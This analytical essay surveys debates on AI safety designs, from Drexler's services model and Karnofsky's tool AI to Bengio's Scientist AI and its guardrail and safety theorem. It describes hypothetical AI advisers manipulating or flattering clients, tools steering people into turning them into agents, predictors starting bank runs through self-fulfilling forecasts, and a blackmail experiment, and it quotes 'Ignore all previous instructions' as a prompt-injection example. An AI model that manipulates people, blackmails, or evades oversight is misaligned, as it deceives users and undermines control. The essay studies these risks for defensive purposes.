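They also disagreed about what evidence to start from. Ngo observed that the only general intelligences we know of, humans, are individuals with open-ended goals, so we could reasonably expect machines to be similar. Shah thought the history of technology was better evidence than the history of evolution. Ngo replied that no past technology had been a collection of services able to do every human task. That reply seems fair, and it leaves both analogies rather weak.

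Shah and Ngo discussed an AI that advises the head of a company. Shah imagined people using it as he used Google Maps, nearly always following its suggestions but checking that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo thought this would leave people with little more than the power to stop the AI, which would effectively be the chief executive, with humans as the board. He added that chief executives are about as close as people come to maximisers, since they have a fairly clear measure of success and may do almost anything to improve it. Shah was unsure whether a very good adviser of this kind would amount to an agent with an open-ended goal.

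Even if services came first, Ngo expected unified agents to overtake them eventually. He argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, and the chance that people eventually build them is more than one in ten, then agents are the bigger threat. This holds if services are certain to arrive, but it leaves out the possibility that services might help control agents. Shah thought that if agents arrived long enough after services, people could use services to build institutions that control new agents much as governments control most people. Ngo thought the necessary global coordination was unlikely.

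One of the three doubts Scott Alexander raised in his review on Slate Star Codex was about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which they get from knowing about thousands of other things. Drexler accepts that such tasks may need systems with broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but maintains that these could still be services. Even if they are called services, they would lack much of the narrowness that made services seem safe.

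Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. If developers produced common sense by letting systems compete in simulated worlds, the process would resemble evolution, and the systems might develop drives like ours, possibly without the developers noticing. Drexler thinks skills learned in a human-like environment can still be used for bounded tasks, but he agrees that this kind of training carries its own risks.

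Alexander still doubted whether agency can be separated from thinking. People choose with a purpose where to look, which book to read next and whom to ask for advice. Systems that direct their own inquiries may outperform those that don't. The bridge designer shows that a system can direct a search without pursuing any goal beyond the result. A research project that lasts for years is a harder case, because choosing what to investigate next is a large part of the work.

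### What happened after 2019

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler had neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on a very wide range of data and then adapt to many uses. A single model was soon translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions, whereas Drexler's report had left the impression that developers would automate the economy by training a separate model from scratch for each task.

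In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He said that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models were very different from what he had anticipated. He also admitted that they weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because one system could do so much. General agents now seemed easier to achieve than he had thought, and he expected that people would probably develop them. He also worried that a model able to imitate any kind of person could readily act out a dangerous one.

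But he thought that the abstract model still fitted. Developers can easily turn a general model into a specialist with a little extra training or just an instruction. Companies were also using language models to generate training data and give feedback to other models, which is the kind of automated AI research he had predicted in his three-line argument. The models had acquired broad knowledge mainly by predicting text, without having to act in a simulated world, which partly answers Alexander's worry about training.

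This last development was also awkward for Ngo. He had suspected AI researchers of a bias towards agents, and said he would withdraw the objection if most of them took AGI from learning by example as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. The success of language models largely met that condition. He had also expected research on general agents to proceed alongside narrow services and overtake them. Instead, general text predictors overtook the narrow services, and developers then adapted them into both services and agents.

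In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, two people argued about whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence for or against Drexler's model. One said that the world effectively had only a handful of AIs, because the copies of GPT-4 were identical, with the same memories and much the same values, and a few big laboratories had produced a few big models instead of a market in components. The other replied that the copies did not plot or coordinate with one another, and that each did a bounded job for its user, exactly as Drexler had described.

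Both were partly right, the first about how developers made the models and the second about how people used them. Drexler had expected specialisation in both, but by 2023 it was common only in use. This reduces safety. If a bridge's designer, simulator and critic are all adapted from the same model, they are more likely to make the same mistake about wind than if they had separate origins.

Drexler is more confident in his more recent retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant, that coordinating them has become central, and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks instead of pursuing goals autonomously. For the first claim, he cites a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from compound systems, which supports a trend but not dominance.

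A chat model running in a loop with tools is both a compound system and an agent, so counting a system's parts doesn't show whether it has a central agent. It matters more whether one component controls all the others, and whether that component stops when its task is finished.

Some evidence supports Drexler on this point, since the published incidents show overreach but little sign of a lasting goal. But a system that stays focused on its task can still exceed its bounds. Drexler's retrospective relies on institutional structure to prevent that. Separate systems would propose, criticise, carry out and monitor each plan, and people would choose between plans. Companies can build such structures around a general model, but the model's success doesn't show that they will.

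## Whether asking for advice is safer than delegating action

The simplest way to leave choices to people is to build an AI that only recommends actions. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed using even a vastly superhuman system this way. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then executes that action. A tool performs the same calculation but displays the result instead, along with the likely consequences and other high-scoring options. Programmers can build either one as long as the calculation is a separate step in the code, as Karnofsky thought it was in nearly all existing software. For example, Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could answer out loud or list its best guesses with a score for each.

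He thought it was a category error to say that the tool "wants" something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything. In his view, it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but nobody should expect it to trick them.

Karnofsky also answered the usual objections. If a tool needs more data, it can list what to collect and why, and people can decide whether to do so. If people want it to improve itself, they can run the improvement for a fixed number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. He accepted that somebody might release an agent to win a race for power, but argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so he saw security as the remedy.

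He preferred tools mainly because people could test them. He put the chance of disaster from a supposedly friendly superintelligent agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked its goals, because complex plans usually fail without feedback.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, allowed that a tool AI might turn out to be the best design. He denied that it was an obvious solution, or that people could build one safely without the skills needed to build a safe agent.

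He started with the calculation step, which Karnofsky had sketched as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the best. But even map software takes shortcuts instead of checking every route, and those shortcuts partly determine which route it finds. On harder problems, finding good shortcuts is most of the difficulty. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could outdo humanity at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. So the step Karnofsky treated as harmless calculation already contains most of the power people fear in an agent.

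That seems right, but a powerful search doesn't have to look for ways to influence the world. A route planner works out what would happen if the driver took the motorway. Because it doesn't also work out what would happen if it displayed that route, it can't choose what to display for its effect on the driver. The difference between advising and acting is smaller for a planner that writes and runs its own code, because it is already acting, if only inside a computer.

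Yudkowsky next argued that people can't check what they don't understand. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the real reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

Requiring plans that the user can understand means scoring the system partly on the user's state of mind, and each way of doing this has a problem. If the system is scored on whether the user's beliefs turn out true, it might give a bleak, self-fulfilling forecast. If it is scored on how well things turn out, it might tell the user something false because believing it leads to a good result. If it is scored on the user's happiness, it might recommend drugs.

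But answers differ greatly in how hard they are to check, as Yudkowsky's own examples show. The Rubik's cube took thirty years of research, but anyone can check a 20-move solution in a minute by turning the cube. A laboratory can make the protein and see whether it shrinks tumours in mice, though it would miss a side effect that takes twenty years to appear. The pawn move is harder to check, because the only real tests are to play on or to ask another strong program. Asking for advice therefore protects most when an answer is hard to find but easy to test, and much less when a plan's value depends on a long chain of events that nobody can test in advance.

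### Harm without bad intent

A plan can also do harm no matter who carries it out. The clearest example is a test case Karnofsky proposed in the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He suggested taking a workable approximation of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and having it print its best policy instead of following it. People would ask what effects the policy would have, adjust the program until the answers looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

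Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own inputs, so it can't represent a goal about the outside world. He also raised a problem that applies to any tool. Suppose someone asks for a way to free up a large amount of computer storage, and the best plan overwrites everyone's music collection. The tool will list this effect only if it has information that people care about music. It can't list every effect, because any action has far too many for anyone to read. The user may then approve the plan and destroy the music, even though the tool hasn't deceived them.

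Karnofsky replied that software developers solve this sort of problem all the time. No user could follow the calculations inside Google Maps, yet it displays its predictions and much of the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky gave the counterexample of the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out, and said he might look into it.

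Google Maps is a convenient example for Karnofsky because its mistakes are frequent and usually do little harm. Drivers who end up at a closed road report it, and the next version improves. People could develop tools for designing bridges or drugs in much the same way, with more careful testing. But experience would be little help with a plan that they can carry out only once, such as a reform of the world's financial system.

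In the same reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. One fairly clear gain is that a person who sees a fault in a plan can refuse it, and a tool has no other way to carry the plan out. That protection is worth having, but it doesn't cover faults the person can't see.

### Would a tool plan to become an agent?

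The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, gave another reason to worry about the plans themselves. His argument grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control.
2. The best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively.
3. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is uniquely good at achieving things.
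4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

The plan need not say so openly. It might be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or copies the AI's software into one. It might also lead people to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends, much like Ngo's case of a company whose adviser is effectively its chief executive.

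The third step holds only if the tool can represent itself as something people could redeploy. A map program can't, but a tool that advises a laboratory on how to work faster probably could, since any manager might think of letting the AI run the robots overnight. The fourth step depends on which outcomes the tool is instructed to count against a plan. If an agent would be likely to overspend or mislead a regulator, an accurate planner would predict this, and would rate the plan lower if its instructions gave those outcomes any weight. An instruction to find a cure by any means would give them none, so the planner would not lower its rating.

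Armstrong concluded that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. This doesn't follow, because a system can find a plan without having a motive to see it carried out. If someone asked the same planner for the easiest way to erase its own memory, it could return that plan just as readily. A motive would appear only if the system were selected for getting its plans adopted. Armstrong partly recognised this when he said that whether the tool would try to mislead people depends on how they had programmed its preferences.

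Even if tools have no motive to become agents, *Tools want to become agents* is still a good warning that harmless planners can produce dangerous plans. One commenter on it argued that a tool told to do something and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Another replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but following the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. A third imagined a machine with two modules that sells one on eBay to reduce costs, because today's problem needs only the other. A tool could recommend the same sale, and its owner might agree and regret it the next day.

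People could easily refuse a plan that openly asked for an agent, but they would find it harder to spot a plan that created one as a side effect. In the comments, Armstrong claimed only that, in a toy example, a tool's best plan would be to become an agent, and said that finding out how far this generalises would be a much longer project.

### Good results and accepted advice

Developers can score advice in a way that rewards finding a good plan without rewarding getting it adopted. Drexler distinguishes between optimising advice for the results of giving it and optimising it for the results it would have if people acted on it.

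Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise. The client adopts it half the time if the adviser describes it plainly, and 90 per cent of the time if the adviser uses manipulative wording. An adviser scored on expected results gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the plain wording and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the manipulative wording, so it has a strong reason to manipulate. An adviser scored on the results *if the client follows the advice* gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by manipulating.

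Scoring an adviser on expected results can also distort its choice of plan. Suppose the adviser must always speak plainly, and the client would accept a plan worth 10 only 50 per cent of the time. A second plan is worth only 6 but flatters the client, who would accept it 90 per cent of the time. The second plan has the higher expected result, 5.4 against 5, so an adviser scored this way would recommend it. An adviser scored on the results a plan would have if followed would recommend the first, better plan.

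This makes Karnofsky's claim about trickery more precise. A program that only displays its plan may still have an incentive to mislead people if its score depends on how the display affects them. Excluding that effect from the score removes the incentive.

But both wordings score 10, so the adviser has no reason to prefer the plain one. Something else has to break the tie, such as a separate score for clarity. The definition of "follows the advice" also matters. If frightened patients stick to a treatment more strictly, frightening wording might raise the treatment's value among those who accept it from 10 to 11, which would again give the adviser a reason to frighten people. To avoid this, the score has to be based on a fixed set of actions, carried out equally well whatever the wording.

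An adviser that ignores whether people will accept its advice can also be useless, like a doctor who prescribes a perfect diet that nobody can keep to. Drexler suggests that oracles offer several options, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks. The patient can then choose a diet they are willing to follow, without the adviser having to steer them towards it.

### Approval, competition and hidden effects

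Developers often train general-purpose models on ratings from people who have read an answer but have not yet seen whether its advice works, and rarely on anything as clean as Drexler's second score. If raters approve of the manipulative wording more often, training will favour it, even though nobody told the system to get its plans adopted. In one respect this is worse than scoring expected results, because the plan's real value does not affect the score. A worthless plan that pleases 90 per cent of raters would score higher than an excellent one that pleases half.

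The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns about this tendency to please, which researchers call sycophancy. It compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health and not strictly the patient's preferences. It also points out that AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models might express about AI development, a subject on which people may badly need honest advice. Developers could instead wait and score advice by its results, but this could take years for a cancer treatment, and training would again depend on the advice's effects on the world.

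Competition can have the same effect as a bad score. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Even if every company trained its adviser on the results of following its advice, the advisers would still differ in style, and customers might keep paying for the most convincing ones. A company can also add persuasion after training, with a few lines of code around an honest model. *Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that an AI can write many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive.

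Neither of Drexler's scores helps with hidden effects. The plan's value of 10 is an estimate, and if it leaves out the music collection, the adviser will recommend the destructive plan in plain words.

### How persuasive AI already is

The best current evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with that group, in points.

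| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat the debaters even though they included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool then let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

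In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won largely because it wrote more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

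This suggests that manipulative advice would be hard to detect by its style. The AI's instructions were to persuade people by giving them information, so its messages would have looked much like a thorough and helpful adviser's. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between a partner's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

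Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. This gives some protection to an organisation that reviews its decisions regularly, but much less to one that has to approve an irreversible plan on the day it gets the advice.

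The participants were also judging claims about public policy in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A superhuman research plan would be much harder to judge, but the hospital's staff would have months, relevant training and a laboratory. The experiments are therefore better evidence about unaided judgement than about what experts can check when they can run tests. Given the result for the slowed-down AI, an easy precaution might be to limit how much an adviser may write and how fast. But a one-page recommendation would also give the staff less of the reasoning to check.

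## Predictors trained without a stake in outcomes

An AI system can influence people without recommending anything, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a regulator publishes a system's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this year. If the published figure is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5 per cent. If it is above 50 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 95 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 95 per cent would therefore both be accurate if published. Over many such banks, either would incur an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.20, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 30 per cent. Scoring the system on accuracy would discourage a forecast of 30 per cent, but it wouldn't favour the forecast that keeps the bank safe over the one that would probably ruin it.

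Slightly different numbers make the problem worse. If a panic made failure 99 per cent likely, the alarming forecast would average a penalty of only 0.06, because ruined banks would be easier to predict than sound ones. A system scored on how its own published forecasts turned out could then learn to start bank runs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same point with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game for Brazil. (LawZero is a non-profit institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.)

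One remedy is to ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads the forecast. That question has a single answer, say 8 per cent, because a forecast can't frighten depositors who never see it. Researchers call a system that answers such questions a counterfactual oracle. In a typical design, a random device hides a small share of the answers from everyone, and only those answers are scored in training, so the system can't improve its score by influencing readers.

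The remedy makes scoring slow. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the developers need a hundred questions for every score, and they have to wait for each outcome. The oracle's answer also predicts only what would happen if nobody published it. If rumours alone would give the bank a 60 per cent chance of failing, the correct counterfactual answer is 60 per cent, but publishing it would set off the run that raises the risk to 95 per cent. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but the regulator still has to work out how publishing the answer would change the risk.

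### Predicting an agent without being one

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a system that can answer both kinds of question about the bank, including what publication would do, without any stake in the result. They distinguish between predicting what an agent will do and being an agent. A predictor given a description of the fictional emails from Anthropic's blackmail experiment might put the chance of blackmail at 80 per cent. It would need a good understanding of threats and embarrassing affairs, but it would output only a number, and the supervisor would receive no threat. In terms of Bengio's three pillars, it would have plenty of intelligence but few affordances and no goal.

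The paper develops the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. That proposal combined a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator overseen by a neutral estimator. The 2026 paper calls these parts the Explainer and the Predictor, and a scaffold of ordinary code controls which answers are released.

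Earlier work on oracles mostly looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that already existed and might want to escape. Bengio and colleagues hope to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarised the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Honesty here means only that an answer depends on the evidence and the system's starting assumptions, not on what the answer will cause, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

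### Separating claims from facts

LawZero illustrates the design with a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system's information would come from laboratory measurements, chemistry papers and, presumably, boasts on internet forums.

A language model trained on such text would learn to imitate its authors. Scientist AI would first put the text through *contextualisation*, which records direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It records everything else as a communication act, meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. A forum post about the toxin would become "user U wrote in 2024 that X, Y and Z produce it", which is true even if U was lying. The claim that the earth is constantly accelerating upwards would appear only as a record that the Flat Earth Society's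 website stated it in 2025.

Bengio (2025) called this a "truthification pipeline" in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The pipeline's main purpose is to prevent mimicry. The Predictor would have to explain why people write stories about machines fighting for survival, rather than learn to continue those stories. LawZero also expects contextualisation to weaken attacks that hide commands in text. "Ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that somebody wrote those words, though LawZero says this needs more study.

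Nobody has yet shown how to do the sorting. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and the boundary between factual statements and communication acts isn't entirely settled. LawZero's introduction gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while the paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. The paper's rule protects better against a mistaken consensus, but it leaves few certified facts outside mathematics and measurement. In most subjects, the Predictor would therefore have to learn what "x is true" means from records that only report people saying x.

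### From evidence to a probability

Bengio and colleagues address that difficulty with the Explainer, which proposes hidden facts that could account for the records. Whenever a source claims x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. Training then adjusts the Predictor's probability that x is true, as well as its probability that people will say x.

How often a recipe is reported to work can differ from how likely it is to work, given such a report. Suppose 10 per cent of toxin recipes work, and chemists report success for 90 per cent of the recipes that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 recipes, 9 work and get a favourable report, and 18 don't work but still get one. A system that predicts text would learn that favourable reports appear 27 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recipe works, given a favourable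 report, is 9 in 27, or 33 per cent.

That updated probability is called the posterior. The paper writes it as

P*ₙ*( · ) = P₀( · | D*ₙ*)

where P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities for different causal models of the world, and D*ₙ* is the dataset of *n* records. The prior favours models with short descriptions. Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for every statement in natural language, so a neural network, the Predictor Q, learns to approximate it. The training objective reaches zero only when Q agrees with the posterior on every question.

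For the toxin question, the network could return a quick estimate. To improve it, the Explainer might suggest that the answer depends on whether the substance made in step Y is stable. If Q gives a 70 per cent chance that it is stable, a 70 per cent chance that the recipe works if the substance is stable, and a 20 per cent chance that the recipe works if it is not, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 55 per cent, the figure in LawZero's example. In practice, the system would average over many such suggestions, which people could also inspect as an explanation of the estimate.

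Yudkowsky's argument that a brilliant answer requires a powerful search applies to the Explainer, because good explanations are rare among possible ones. The design still uses that search, but is meant to ensure that the search is for explanations of the data and that nothing rewards an explanation for what happens after somebody reads it.

### Training that ignores consequences

In *consequence-invariant* training, the effects of a model's released outputs don't influence which model the developers end up with. The Predictor would learn about banks from a fixed archive, and no forecast can change whether a bank in the archive failed, so starting a bank run wouldn't improve its score. The rule also forbids less obvious feedback, such as releasing ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts most often came true.

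The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own forecasts. The regulator could ask what will happen to the bank if it publishes 5 per cent, 95 per cent or nothing. The paper writes do( · ) for an action that sets a variable from outside, and says that a released forecast *q* should satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

where *y* is the bank's failure and *x* is the background information. In words, the forecast should still be correct once people have reacted to it. Both 5 and 95 per cent pass, and the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule that people have audited, such as preferring the less harmful one.

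Sometimes no forecast would be correct once released. Suppose a forecast above 50 per cent would bring in a rescuer and cut the bank's risk to 5 per cent, while a lower one would leave it at 95 per cent. The paper lets the scaffold release whichever figure comes closest to being correct. Here that is roughly 50 per cent, which would be wrong by about 45 percentage points whether it was just above or just below the threshold.

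The complete system steers events when its scaffold picks 5 per cent to save the bank. But its preference is written in code, where a regulator can read it and object to it, which is an advantage over a system scored on its published forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. The definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails on every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and published forecasts can influence its direction. A Predictor that drove the marker towards position 5 from both sides would break the symmetry, because its mirror image would drive the marker towards −5. But the definition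 permits a Predictor that drives the marker towards 0, because that Predictor is its own mirror image.

The paper acknowledges that gap and accepts that the property would be hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour. Another gap is that even if developers avoid selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts by using a fixed archive for each training run, the market will select for them if they produce the best record and customers prefer the forecaster with the best record.

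### The guardrail

The Predictor estimates that the toxin recipe has a 55 per cent chance of working. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold uses the Predictor again to estimate the chance of a harm the designers have specified, both if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. In LawZero's example, release would have a 30 per cent chance of causing the harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure and returns the symbol "noprediction".

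Formally, the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk would be 1 per cent without the answer and 30 per cent with it, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75, which would exceed any sensible threshold.

Using log-odds makes the rule much stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. With α set at 1, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, but release one that raised a risk from 30 to 50 per cent. Designers would presumably choose a much lower threshold, which would lead to more refusals.

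A refusal can also leak information. If the system answers "2 per cent" for useless recipes and refuses to answer for promising ones, a persistent user can identify the promising ones from the refusals. Refusing all questions about toxins would stop the leak, but also make the system useless to people working on antidotes. The rule also depends on it being safe not to answer. Hospitals face many situations in which not answering carries its own risk, and Bengio and colleagues note that such situations need a separate analysis.

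### The safety theorem

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of certain dangerous answers could let them through while seeming accurate about everything else. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They also choose a limit, A_safe, on how much the whole deployment may add to the log-odds of H compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is *dangerous* if its deployment exceeds that limit even with the guardrail on:

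logit P*ₙ*(H | do(release guarded answers)) − logit P*ₙ*(H | do(release nothing)) > A_safe

Here "logit" means log-odds. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior P*ₙ*, not from the Predictor under examination.

The proof then groups Predictors by their *loss*, a measure of how far they are from the posterior. Training starts from a random setting of the network's parameters, and each possible setting gives a different Predictor. A *loss band* contains all those with nearly the same loss. Bands are useful because training obviously moves a network from high loss to low loss, and the theorem doesn't need to say anything about that movement. It only needs to know how common dangerous Predictors are among those that are about equally accurate. It says that, at every step *t* of training,

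ν*ₜ*(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the Predictor at step *t* is dangerous. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. If at most one in a trillion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a million times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

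The theorem holds because the chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each, and an average can't exceed its largest term. It assumes that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as algebraic once one grants the assumption about C_bad. The theorem doesn't show that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is small, because that depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, for which the paper has only informal arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, nevertheless calls the probability of a dangerous system extremely small under clearly stated conditions.

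### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy people. Harming each person might take 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

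They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the intuition depends heavily on something close to independence. If one misunderstanding, such as failing to recognise flattery as a risk, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be nearer 1 in 100. Neural networks learn general patterns, so a network that gets one question wrong tends to get similar questions wrong too.

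With the toxin question, this could happen if a Predictor knew a great deal of chemistry but had learned nothing about what people do with its answers. It would estimate the same risk with or without release, so the difference would be zero and the guardrail would block nothing. The huge number of resulting mistakes would all come from one omission, without any scheming by the Predictor. To prevent this, the paper requires training to include enough questions about harm that such a blind spot would increase the loss, which should remove it by the end of training. But R_shell is the worst fraction in *any* band, including those that training passes through earlier, when a network may well have learned chemistry but not yet how people use it.

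An appendix replaces the theorem's two factors with a more detailed bound for each band. In slightly simplified notation it is

exp(K + K₀ + log N − *d*Ψ)

The number *d* is roughly how many questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous Predictors become rarer as *d* grows. N counts the patterns of error that would allow the harm. K₀ measures how far random initialisation favours those patterns, and K how far training happens to favour them. The hope is that *d* is large enough for the last term to far outweigh the others. If *d* were a billion, Ψ a millionth and the other terms 100 in total, the bound would be e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If Ψ were ten times smaller, the bound would be 1, which is no guarantee. Nobody has measured Ψ, and according to the paper, the last term could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

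Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect C_bad to be small. If training never rewards a Predictor for causing something, it doesn't directly favour Predictors that cause H. This is a good argument against expecting a network that schemes because training rewarded scheming, but a weaker one against expecting shortcuts. For example, most disasters that people worry about in a given week don't happen, so a network could reduce its loss early in training by giving every disaster a low probability. Training would favour that habit even without any signal about consequences.

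No one can directly compute either factor. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The bands that matter most are also nearly impossible to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts the world well.

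The argument also needs the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. If it weren't, almost every highly accurate Predictor would be dangerous too, and R_shell would be close to 1. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, well below a threshold of 0.1, and the increases add up. The total is 10, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into about 2 per cent. The paper says that any real deployment would require establishing how small risks combine, and suggests a running risk budget as one possibility.

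For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, the appendix gives a simpler result that needs no claim about rarity. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor will eventually be safe too. However, all real training stops early, and the result does not cover that case.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

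The paper judges danger by the posterior. If the dataset contains nothing about a new kind of pathogen, the posterior may give a low probability to a harm that is actually likely. A Predictor that reproduced this error exactly would have zero loss and count as safe. The paper therefore excludes errors due to missing data. It also excludes deliberate misuse and errors due to limited computation, and leaves systems of interacting Predictors for later work. It does not explain how to choose H. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

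Bengio has also claimed that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. The formal version of this claim is a property called epistemic caution. At one setting, a Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior probability is below 90 per cent. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but only by assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Any finite system could still be confidently wrong occasionally, especially about unusual questions, and a superhuman research system would be asked many of those.

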